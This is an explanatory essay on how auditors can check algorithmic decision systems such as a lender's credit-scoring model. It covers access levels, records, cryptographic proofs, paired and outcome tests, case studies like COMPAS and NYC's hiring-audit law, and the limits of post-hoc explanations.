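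The log is the easiest to classify. It records what the system did, and an auditor could use it to test for discrimination without knowing the formula.

The sentence about £5,000 is harder to classify. It tells the applicant what output to expect from a different input, which is how NIST's white paper illustrates explainability. It also helps the applicant make a decision, which is how the white paper first describes interpretability. The framework's questions don't resolve this, because "How did you reach this decision?" and "Why did you refuse me?" can have the same answer.

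The minutes are the hardest record to classify. The 2020 draft called for reasons for outputs, but the minutes give a reason for a rule. The 2021 final text would accept them as evidence about a process. Under the 2023 framework they belong to transparency, which covers design decisions and who made them, so they should answer "what happened". But the auditor reads them to find out why the lender penalises district B. The framework reserves "why" for decisions "made by the system", whereas the lender's managers decided to have the penalty and would have to justify it to a court or regulator.

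A regulator that asked the lender for "transparency, explainability and interpretability" could therefore receive a formula, a log and a sentence explaining what a score means, but not the minutes. It would do better to ask for the formula, the log and the minutes by name.

### The revision

NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future work. In June, NIST still offered version 1.0 on its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, and said there that a revision was under way. NIST has also begun a companion document on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

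The name of the subject has also changed. NIST's main web page on AI, which the agency last updated on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

The Action Plan doesn't require any change to the definitions of transparency, explainability or interpretability. Its instructions are more likely to affect the section on fairness, which covers equity, demographic balance and bias in data and institutions. An auditor examining the district penalty could still use the framework's definitions to request information about it, but might find less in the new version about why a difference between ethnic groups should count as a risk.

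## What makes a system auditable

Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be "systematically and independently evaluated for compliance with predefined standards", and they include the company's processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining the system. A regulator that wants the lender's model to be auditable needs a definition from a source like this because NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI does not include auditability. Under this definition, an auditor needs a standard to check against, access to the system, records of how the company built and used it, proof that the version examined is the one in use, and independence from the company.

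An auditor can check specific rules, such as a ban on using ethnicity as an input or a limit of 10 percentage points on the difference in approval rates between two ethnic groups. "Is the lender's model fair?" is too vague to answer. The lender's old formula doesn't use ethnicity, but it could easily exceed the limit on approval rates if most people in district B belong to one group. Verma and colleagues report that AI regulations tend to state general principles that companies and auditors struggle to put into practice, and that existing audit frameworks differ in scope, measures and methods.

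Independence depends partly on who employs the auditor. Diakopoulos thinks a product team's examination of its own system is better called "evaluation" or "assurance" than an audit. Outside firms can also have conflicts of interest, particularly if they work as consultants too. A firm that had advised the lender to score people by district would have to criticise its own advice. Verma and colleagues suggest that companies rotate their external auditors. They also point out that regulations give independent auditors too little protection from lawsuits.

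### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table applies the main ones to the lender's learned model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor submits | How the model treats the cases the auditor tries |
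| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close a case came to a different result |
| White-box | All the parameters and internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | Where failures are likely, and what information the model represents internally |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests | Where a penalty came from, and whether the lender knew about it |

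Black-box access is enough for some important findings. Verma and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need to know how IBM's program worked to find that it misclassified about 35% of dark-skinned women but only 1% of light-skinned men. IBM later released more diverse training data and improved its software.

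Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. A description of how the lender trains its models would not show what this model does with an address.

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, because no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave unless the auditor can assume something about how it works. If the auditor knows that the lender uses a simple points formula, four well-chosen applicants are enough to reveal it. The auditor can't do this with the learned model. Suppose that it penalises an address in district B for only 1% of the profiles an applicant might have. An auditor who tests n random profiles, each with both addresses, will miss the penalty with probability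 0.99ⁿ, and so needs 299 profiles for a 95% chance of finding it. If the penalty affects one profile in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000.

White-box access lets an auditor search more efficiently. A program can calculate how the score responds to tiny changes in each input, then use the results to move step by step towards the applicants whom the model treats most differently. Casper and colleagues report that this kind of search finds weaknesses in image classifiers much better than unguided querying does. It is harder to use on language models, because text can only change by whole words or characters, but researchers have found ways around this.

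White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor could compare many conversations, or could train a small program to predict from the chatbot's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no such program succeeds, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for ethnicity in the lender's model in the same way, although finding it would not prove that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly.

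An auditor with access only to the model might find the district penalty but never learn that the lender's staff had reported it a year before launch. Their report would be in the lender's internal test results, which are outside-the-box information. Training data can also contain problems nobody has noticed. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets.

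Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or having them work on the company's premises. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

### Records

An auditor can query the current model at any time, but can only study past decisions if the lender kept records of them. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations should make the whole process of automated decision-making reviewable. For each stage, they would decide in advance what a reviewer will need and record it:

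- Commissioning: what the system is for, what risks the lender identified, and what it bought from suppliers. The minutes of the meeting that chose the district penalty belong here.
- Model building: where the past loans came from, how staff prepared the data, and how they trained and tested the model.
- Decision-making: the data and score for each applicant, whether a loan officer overruled the score, and what happened afterwards.
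- Investigation: what auditors examined, what they found and what the lender disclosed.

Cobbe and colleagues took this approach from English administrative law, in which courts reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether officials reached it properly, not whether it was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but they must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer could apply that test to a model by examining which features its designers selected, what data they trained it on, and what data went into a particular decision. Most of this doesn't require understanding the model's calculations. However, a list of inputs may not reveal that one of them is a proxy for something else, as district may be for ethnicity.

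Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review them, because keeping every possible record can obscure what matters. A reviewable system therefore needs intelligible records, even if its model isn't intelligible. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff don't realise that anyone will want a record. If nobody at the lender wrote down why the district penalty is 8 points, an auditor may never find out, even if nobody meant to conceal the reason.

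Records are more useful if an auditor can connect them. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, holds that traceability covers a system's purpose and how its developers built it, as well as how it operated. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct what produced a system's behaviour at a given time, including who was responsible. Suppose the lender refused an applicant on 3 March. The log gives a score of 8 from version 7 of the model, a training record identifies the loans used to train version 7, and a signed form names the manager who approved that version. If the log omits the version number, the auditor can't tell which training record and approval form apply to this applicant.

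Missing records can let misuse go unnoticed. According to Verma and colleagues, Buenos Aires linked its street cameras to a facial recognition system for finding fugitives in 2019, without proper oversight, logs or records of its accuracy. It took a lawsuit to reveal that police had improperly searched for nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives. At least 140 people had been wrongfully stopped or arrested. The city froze the system in 2020, and a court declared it unconstitutional two years later.

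Record-keeping also creates problems. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about it and found tensions between internal and external requirements, as well as resistance from employees. They warn that people may change how they work if they know the records will be inspected, and that the records may expose information about staff and customers. The lender's managers, for instance, might start settling difficult questions by telephone, leaving little in the minutes for an auditor to examine.

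### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Good access and complete records are of little use if the lender shows the auditor one model and runs another. A black-box audit reliably shows how a system would behave in practice only if the lender uses the same version on real applicants and the software can't recognise a test. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour depends on both conditions. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) note in *Accountable Algorithms*.

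As a safeguard, a trusted body can examine a program and sign a short code computed from its file. If the lender changes the penalty from 8 points to 9, the file no longer matches the code. Anyone with a copy of the program can check it against the code, but an applicant can't check what is running on the lender's servers.

Kroll and colleagues propose a method that would let applicants check without seeing the formula. It uses a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The lender runs its formula through a program that produces a short code, called the commitment, and an opening key. The lender publishes the commitment and keeps the formula and the key secret. Nobody can work out the formula from the commitment. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the formula and the key, anyone can check that they match the commitment. The lender has no practical way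 to find a different formula that would also match.

For each application, the lender would make commitments to three things:

- A, the formula
- B, the applicant's data
- C, the decision

The lender would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In this case, the statement is that applying the formula in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If A is the same for every applicant, they can all be sure that the lender used the same formula, even though none of them has seen it. The lender could also open B for the applicant alone, who could then check it for errors, such as a missed payment that wasn't theirs.

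Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, which means the lender decides every case under the same rules, fixed in advance. Their method can also prove some facts about the rules themselves, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. But procedural regularity doesn't make a rule fair. The lender could prove that it took 8 points from everyone in district B, and the penalty might still be unlawful.

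The lender could also seal nonsense in the envelope or refuse to open it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the lender and assume the worst about the contents. The proof also covers only the software's output, so it wouldn't reveal that a loan officer had approved a friend whom the formula rejected.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code. The lender could prove that its formula never uses ethnicity, but if ethnic groups live in different districts, the formula may still refuse one group much more often, which an auditor can discover only by looking at the results.

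### A paired test

An auditor can check for the district penalty in two ways without an explanation from the lender. One is the paired test, which compares two applications that differ in a single fact. Under the old formula, the refused applicant scores 8 with an address in district B and 16 with one elsewhere. The pass mark is 10, so the address alone determines whether this person gets a loan.

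The formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, so chance can't explain the difference. If loan officers made the final decision, two identical applications might get different answers, and the auditor would need many pairs to separate the effect of the address from the officers' inconsistency.

One pair doesn't show how many people the penalty affects, or whether the lender has a good reason for it. A test can also miss discrimination if the auditor changes the wrong fact. Changing only the applicant's ethnicity wouldn't change the score, because the formula doesn't use it. An auditor who ran only that test might clear the lender even if nearly everyone in district B belonged to one ethnic group.

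### An outcome test

An outcome test compares decisions the lender has already made. Suppose an auditor randomly samples 400 applications from district B and 400 from elsewhere. The lender approved 164 (41%) of the applications from district B and 248 (62%) of the others, a gap of 21 percentage points.

A different sample would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 28 points. An interval calculated like this will contain the true gap for about 95% of samples. Zero is far outside the interval, so the auditor can be confident that the lender really approves a smaller share of applicants from district B.

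The auditor still doesn't know why. A lender that paid no attention to address could have produced the same totals:

| | District B | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earners approved | 56 of 280 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| Higher earners approved | 108 of 120 (90%) | 216 of 240 (90%) |
| All applicants approved | 164 of 400 (41%) | 248 of 400 (62%) |

At each income level, this lender approves the same share of applicants in both districts. Its overall approval rate is lower in district B only because more applicants there are lower earners. An auditor with the lender's records can see this by separating applicants by income, but with only the totals, the auditor couldn't distinguish this lender from one that penalises the district. Even the full table doesn't settle whether the gap is lawful, since a discrimination statute may also restrict rules that disadvantage a group without mentioning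 it.

An outcome test covers everything that affected the real decisions, including data errors and loan officers who overruled the score. But it leaves out people who heard about the penalty and never applied. It can also miss discrimination that another effect cancels out, for example if the lender penalises district B but applicants from there have unusually good payment records.

The two tests work well together because the paired test can show that the address changes decisions, and the outcome test can measure the size of the gap among real applicants. The auditor might learn from an explanation which fact to change in the paired test.

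Outcomes matter even when a rule is easy to read. Verma and colleagues describe, for example, an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used from 2012 to 2023 when checking student grants. It was a simple set of rules based on a student's type of education, their age, and how far they lived from their parents. The rules did not use ethnicity, but they indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. External auditors established this after DUO gave them data and documents. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

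### COMPAS, Apple Card and Rotterdam

In 2016, ProPublica's journalists carried out an outcome test on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, by comparing defendants' scores with whether they later reoffended. Verma and colleagues report that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. It more often mistakenly labelled white defendants low-risk.

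The developer, Northpointe, disputed that this was bias. It argued that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures can be correct. An invented tool that assesses 200 people in each of two groups shows how:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 100 | 60 |
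| Of these, reoffended | 75 (75%) | 45 (75%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 100 | 140 |
| Of these, reoffended | 25 (25%) | 35 (25%) |
| Did not reoffend | 100 | 120 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 25 (25%) | 15 (12.5%) |

People with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe argued for COMPAS. But someone in group X who would not reoffend is twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as a similar person in group Y, which is the kind of gap ProPublica found. The difference arises because half of group X reoffended, compared with 40% of group Y. An auditor could not decide which measure of fairness matters more by reading the formula. That requires a standard, which the courts using COMPAS had not set in advance.

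Verma and colleagues present COMPAS as a case of "auditability gone wrong" because outsiders could not inspect its formula. That seems too sweeping, since their evidence of bias comes from an audit. Outsiders could audit COMPAS for differences in error rates, but defendants could not check how their own scores were calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to use COMPAS, but warned them not to base a decision on it alone and required scores to come with an explanation of the tool's limitations.

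The Apple Card inquiry had a different result. Cobbe and colleagues mention that regulators investigated the card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of explanation for customers. A woman who learned that her husband had a higher limit could not have told whether her sex was the reason, because their incomes or credit histories might also have differed. The regulator could use the lender's records to investigate. With a clear explanation, she might have learned the reason sooner, but she would have had to trust the bank that wrote it.

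The city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Verma and colleagues, people did not know that an algorithm was scoring them and could not see their scores. External audits found that immigration status, single parenthood or personal debt could unjustly lead to an investigation. The city suspended the system after it led to unjustified investigations of many vulnerable people.

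An outcome test is harder to run on a system like Rotterdam's than on a loan model's approval rates. A city detects fraud mainly among the people it investigates, so if the model sends investigators mostly to single parents, the records will contain few fraudsters who aren't single parents. An auditor who relied on those records might conclude that the model was right about single parents. Investigating a random sample of claimants, regardless of their scores, would be a fairer test. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor only has to change one fact about an invented claimant and compare the scores.

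### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some employers to use a form of outcome test. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Enforcement began in July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the audits must be independent and that the city can impose civil penalties for violations.

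*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's effects, describes it as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The required audit is a disparate impact study, which compares a tool's results for different groups. Such a study could report the lender's approval rates of 41% and 62% as a ratio of 0.66. But the city's summary of the law lists no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a poor one on time has met the requirements listed there, though it might still face a discrimination claim. The one-year time limit is also generous, since a tool can change a good deal in that time.

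Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's regulations, a tool substantially assists a decision if its output is the only factor, the most important factor, or a reason to override conclusions based on other factors. An employer that weighted a tool's score, an interview, and a reference equally could conclude that it didn't need an audit.

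This makes compliance hard to measure from outside. If an employer has published no audit, a job applicant can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or doesn't use such a tool. *Null Compliance* found that the law had limited benefit for job seekers, partly because the information was hard to find and use. It warns lawmakers about giving employers so much discretion and relying on the public to hold them accountable.

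In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's own enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems with how it handled complaints. DCI Consulting reports that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

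In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment-law commentators, still cited the Comptroller's findings of "significant enforcement gaps". The department has since become more assertive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, attributes this to the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and to more money and staff. The city has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Stricter enforcement should catch more employers that ignore the law, but it won't lead to an audit of a tool that falls just outside the definition.

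## Whether explanations make audits possible

An auditor can run a paired test or an outcome test without any explanation from the lender. Yet people who write about explainable AI often present explanations as something auditors need. Hosain, Anik and colleagues (2023), in *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability*, write that explainable AI supports "model auditability", but they don't set out how. The reasoning is probably something like this:

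1. To audit a system, an auditor needs to know why it makes the decisions it does.
2. Auditors can learn this from explanations.
3. Auditors can tell whether the explanations are accurate.
4. Explanations therefore make audits possible.

Each premise is true of some audits and false of others.

### Whether an auditor needs to know why

Verma and colleagues require an audit to be "evidence-based", but the evidence does not have to include reasons for the decisions being audited. If the standard limits the gap in approval rates between districts to 10 percentage points, an auditor who finds rates of 41% in one district and 62% in another has found a breach, whatever caused it.

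Other standards do concern reasons. Suppose a statute lets a lender keep a rule that disadvantages one ethnic group if the lender has a good enough business reason for it. The auditor then has to know why the lender penalises district B. That reason is in the minutes of a meeting, and no feature attribution contains it. An attribution of −6 for district shows only that the address lowered the score. The argument therefore uses "why" in two senses. In the first premise, it can mean the lender's justification, but in the claim that auditors can learn why from explanations, it means which inputs mattered, because that is usually all that explanations identify.

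In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) offer a way to tell which questions an auditor can settle by querying a model. They call a property testable if any two models that give the same decision for every input either both have it or both lack it. Sensitivity to an address is testable, but a lender's motive isn't, because two lenders could use identical formulas, one because more borrowers in one district had defaulted and the other out of prejudice. The usual explanation methods would give the same results for both lenders.

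Explanations might still make the auditor's testing much shorter, even if the auditor could manage without them. The lender's learned model has 2,000 features, and an auditor who can test any of them still has to decide which to test and how many applicants to try.

### How many queries an explanation can save

Yadav and colleagues measured this saving mathematically. In the audit they analyze, a data scientist has a model that the auditor can't see. The auditor knows what type of model it is, for example a points formula, and the two sides agree on an explanation method before they start. The auditor then submits a made-up applicant and receives the decision and an explanation. After each reply, the auditor either submits another applicant or stops and gives a verdict. For their main results, Yadav and colleagues assume that the data scientist answers truthfully.

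The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as the address. It is sensitive if there are two possible applicants who differ only in that feature and get different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs until one pair gets different decisions. If a share ε of all pairs would do so, keeping the chance of missing them all below δ takes roughly

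n = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(1 ÷ δ)

pairs. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the exact number is again 299 pairs, or 598 queries.

With the right kind of counterfactual explanation, the auditor needs one query if the model is linear. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a pass mark. If applicants are points in a space with one dimension for each feature, those who score exactly the pass mark form a flat surface. The shortest route from any applicant to that surface is at right angles to it, and so is the direction given by the weights. So if x is the applicant, w is the list of weights and x′ is the nearest applicant who would get the other decision, then

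x′ − x = c × w

for some number c that isn't zero. A feature with a weight of zero is the same in x and x′, and every other feature is different. The auditor only has to look at whether the address changed.

The lender's old formula has weights of 4, −10 and −8, with income measured in units of £10,000. The applicant who scored 8 needs 2 more points. If every feature could take any value, c would be 2 ÷ (4² + 10² + 8²), or 1/90, and the nearest successful applicant would look like this:

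| | Refused applicant | Nearest successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £40,444 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −0.11 |
| In district B (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 0.91 |

The address has changed, so the auditor knows that the formula uses it. The changes are in the ratio 4 : −10 : −8, so the auditor also knows that living in district B counts for four-fifths as much as a missed payment. The auditor still doesn't know the pass mark or the actual number of points, but can answer the question without them.

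Nobody can have −0.11 missed payments or move 9% of the way out of district B, so the applicant could not act on this explanation. The applicant would much prefer the letter that said "With £5,000 more income you would have been approved." But that letter leaves the address unchanged, and an auditor who applied the one-query rule to it would wrongly conclude that the formula ignores addresses. The auditor can rely on fewer queries only if the explanation is the mathematically nearest counterfactual, which a lender writing to its customers has good reason not to send.

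The proof also doesn't cover the lender's learned model, which isn't linear. A counterfactual for someone on £40,000 might change only their payment record, and the auditor would learn nothing about the district penalty at £60,000.

Other types of explanation save fewer queries in the worst case. An anchor is a range of cases that all, or nearly all, get the same decision. Under the old formula, applicants in district B with clean records need an income of £45,000. Suppose the auditor knows that one of them was refused on £40,000, and the lender supplies the anchor "everyone like this who earns between £20,000 and £40,000 is refused." The anchor is true, but an auditor who knows that more income never lowers a score could already infer it from the refusal, so it doesn't help find the threshold. Yadav and colleagues prove that with anchors as unhelpful as this, their auditor needs about as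 many queries as one who learns the whole linear formula without explanations, a number that grows in proportion to the number of features.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the path includes a question about the address, the auditor can stop. If not, the auditor changes one of the answers so that the next case takes a different branch. In the worst case the auditor has to explore every path, so the number of queries grows with the size of the tree.

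Typical cases were much better. In experiments on standard datasets, ordinary anchors more than halved the queries needed to learn a linear model of census incomes to a given accuracy. Yadav and colleagues also checked whether decision trees used a person's sex. A tree with 1,158 nodes, trained on the census data, took 10 queries on average with explanations and 160 with random testing. For a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 and 905. But a tree can test a feature and reach the same decision whatever its value, so an auditor who finds the feature on a path should still confirm that it matters with a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature.

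These results support the modest version of the argument, since an honest explanation of a suitable type can save an auditor hundreds of queries. But the auditor in these proofs already knew which feature to ask about and only had to check mechanically whether it appeared in an explanation, which is easier than what people must do to find an unknown fault.

### Whether people find faults with explanations

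The experiment with wolves and huskies seemed encouraging because LIME's explanations helped most of the students notice the snow, but snow is easy to see and name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the person looking at the explanations doesn't know what the fault might be.

The researchers trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a misleading cue in the training images for one category. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital's tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty. For other models, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to the category associated with it, and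 as sound only if it switched no more than 10%.

When the tag was in the image, feature attributions usually highlighted it for the faulty models, but they often did so for sound models too. The researchers compared the sound models' attributions with a map that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated natural images score below 0.005. Average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the task and the attribution method. An auditor who relied on these attributions could wrongly conclude that a sound model used the tag. Attributions were less useful for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

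Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad highlights pixels. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept that someone has named in advance, such as stripes. Influence functions pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. Participants rated whether they would recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings:

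| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had explanations were somewhat warier of the faulty models, but without a warning no group clearly rejected them. With a warning, only the people using TCAV clearly rejected them. An auditor can use TCAV only for concepts they have thought to test, and if they have already thought to test the address, they could instead submit two applications that differ only in the address.

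*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some types of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown misleading cues, and proposes a way to compare all types on this ability. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain evidence of a fault that its reader overlooks. Adebayo and colleagues also tested only image models. A loan officer might notice the word "district" at the top of a list more easily than a faint patch on an X-ray.

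Even professional data scientists can overlook faults in tables of data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from American census data. Six used a readable model with charts of its rules, and five used SHAP. The researchers had altered the data to create problems that data scientists meet at work. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 spotted this. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice in different forms, and one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

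The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with standard tutorials. Participants tended to favour deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when they saw nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less. Some participants trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available.

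All 11 data scientists in the observed sessions had an explanation tool, so those sessions can't show whether they would have done better without one. In a later experiment with a comparison group, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with machine learning experience questions about a dataset and a model. Those who used charts from explanation tools spent a fifth as long on the task as people without the tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't help either, and took more mental effort.

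Kaur and colleagues think the participants settled for an answer that seemed good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. A person might be asked what change would make the model predict that a 37-year-old survivor had died. They might see that older passengers were less likely to survive and suggest changing the age to 70. That answer is plausible but wrong, because this passenger travelled first class. A lower fare would have changed the prediction. In the experiment, people who were more sceptical and less confident tended to give more accurate answers.

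Professional auditors might use the tools more carefully, since they have more time than volunteers in an experiment and a professional reason to be suspicious. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove novices' use of these tools, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. But efficiency was the problem for the volunteers who finished in a fifth of the time. As a precaution, auditors could write down what they expect an explanation to show, and then query the model to check their reading of it.

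### When the company supplies the explanation

The researchers in these experiments usually wanted people to find the fault, whereas a lender under audit may prefer that nobody finds one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the usefulness of post-hoc explanations depends on this difference.

In a cooperative context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer, for example, wants to give doctors the most helpful explanation it can. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the customer might use the explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

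A bank may be able to give an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. A feature attribution is one of many defensible summaries of the model's calculation, and the bank can influence which summary people see by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model itself.

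In their own tests on a dataset of German loan applicants, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations from a single model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one type of model also worked for another type that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. In some cases, the researchers found it hard to distinguish explanations of a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

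The lender could similarly choose a reference group that turns the refused applicant's −6 for district B into a 0. Researchers have also shown that the explanations a company supplies can hide bias in its model.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that an auditor must be able to query the lender's model to check even that the lender's explanations have something to do with it. But an auditor who can query the model can use their own tests to look for discrimination directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless."

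This appears to contradict the proof that one counterfactual can replace hundreds of queries. The results differ mostly because Yadav and colleagues assume a truthful data scientist, and when they drop that assumption, they come close to agreeing with Bordt and colleagues. If the lender answers every query with a model other than the one it uses for real decisions, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. If the lender gives correct decisions but false explanations, the auditor can check the explanations, but checking may take more queries than the explanations save. Suppose the lender claims that 99% of the applicants within an anchor get the same decision. By the formula that Yadav and colleagues use, the auditor would need about 18,400 queries to estimate the real figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Finding a penalty that affects 1% of pairs takes only 598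 queries without any explanations.

Calling these explanations useless still seems too strong. Suppose the lender explains that an applicant's address lowered their score. The auditor can check this in two queries by submitting the same application with different addresses. If the explanation doesn't mention the address, the auditor has learned almost nothing about its effect, because an accurate explanation can omit a factor that affected the score. An auditor can therefore use a supplied explanation to decide what to investigate, but it isn't a reason to stop investigating.

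A lender determined to hide the penalty won't volunteer such a lead. But many lenders would be unaware of a penalty that their model had learned from old loans, and some would want to know about it. Their interests only partly conflict with the auditor's, and they might send explanations that mention the district without realising why it matters.

### Explanations that the auditor computes

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the auditor can choose and run the explanation method. LIME, for example, needs only black-box access, so the auditor could run it without the lender's help. The auditor could also run SHAP with several reference groups instead of relying on the lender's choice.

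Bordt and colleagues would have little objection to this. They acknowledge that an examiner's tests might resemble explanation algorithms, but say the important thing is that the examiner designs and runs them. The lender could still influence the results through its choice of model, and SHAP values could still be a poor guide to what happens when an input changes.

It also gives the auditor the freedom the lender had before. An auditor who wanted to find fault could run 20 methods and publish the one that made the lender look worst, and the lender could fairly object. Both sides could agree on a method and reference group before the audit, as they do in the XAudit model, but the agreed method may be bad at finding faults that neither side anticipated.

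### White-box access

An auditor who can read the lender's code and training data can check how the lender produced its explanations. Bordt and colleagues accept that this would rule out some kinds of manipulation. The auditor could also retrain the model with different settings and see whether the explanations change.

But reading the code doesn't tell the auditor which explanation is right. The lender may have used one standard method and the auditor may prefer another, both with sensible settings. The auditor also couldn't easily argue that the lender should have chosen a different model if the one it chose predicts repayment well. Some researchers think this kind of access might be enough to assess a range of legal requirements, according to Bordt and colleagues, who want more evidence of what auditors could achieve in practice with limited resources.

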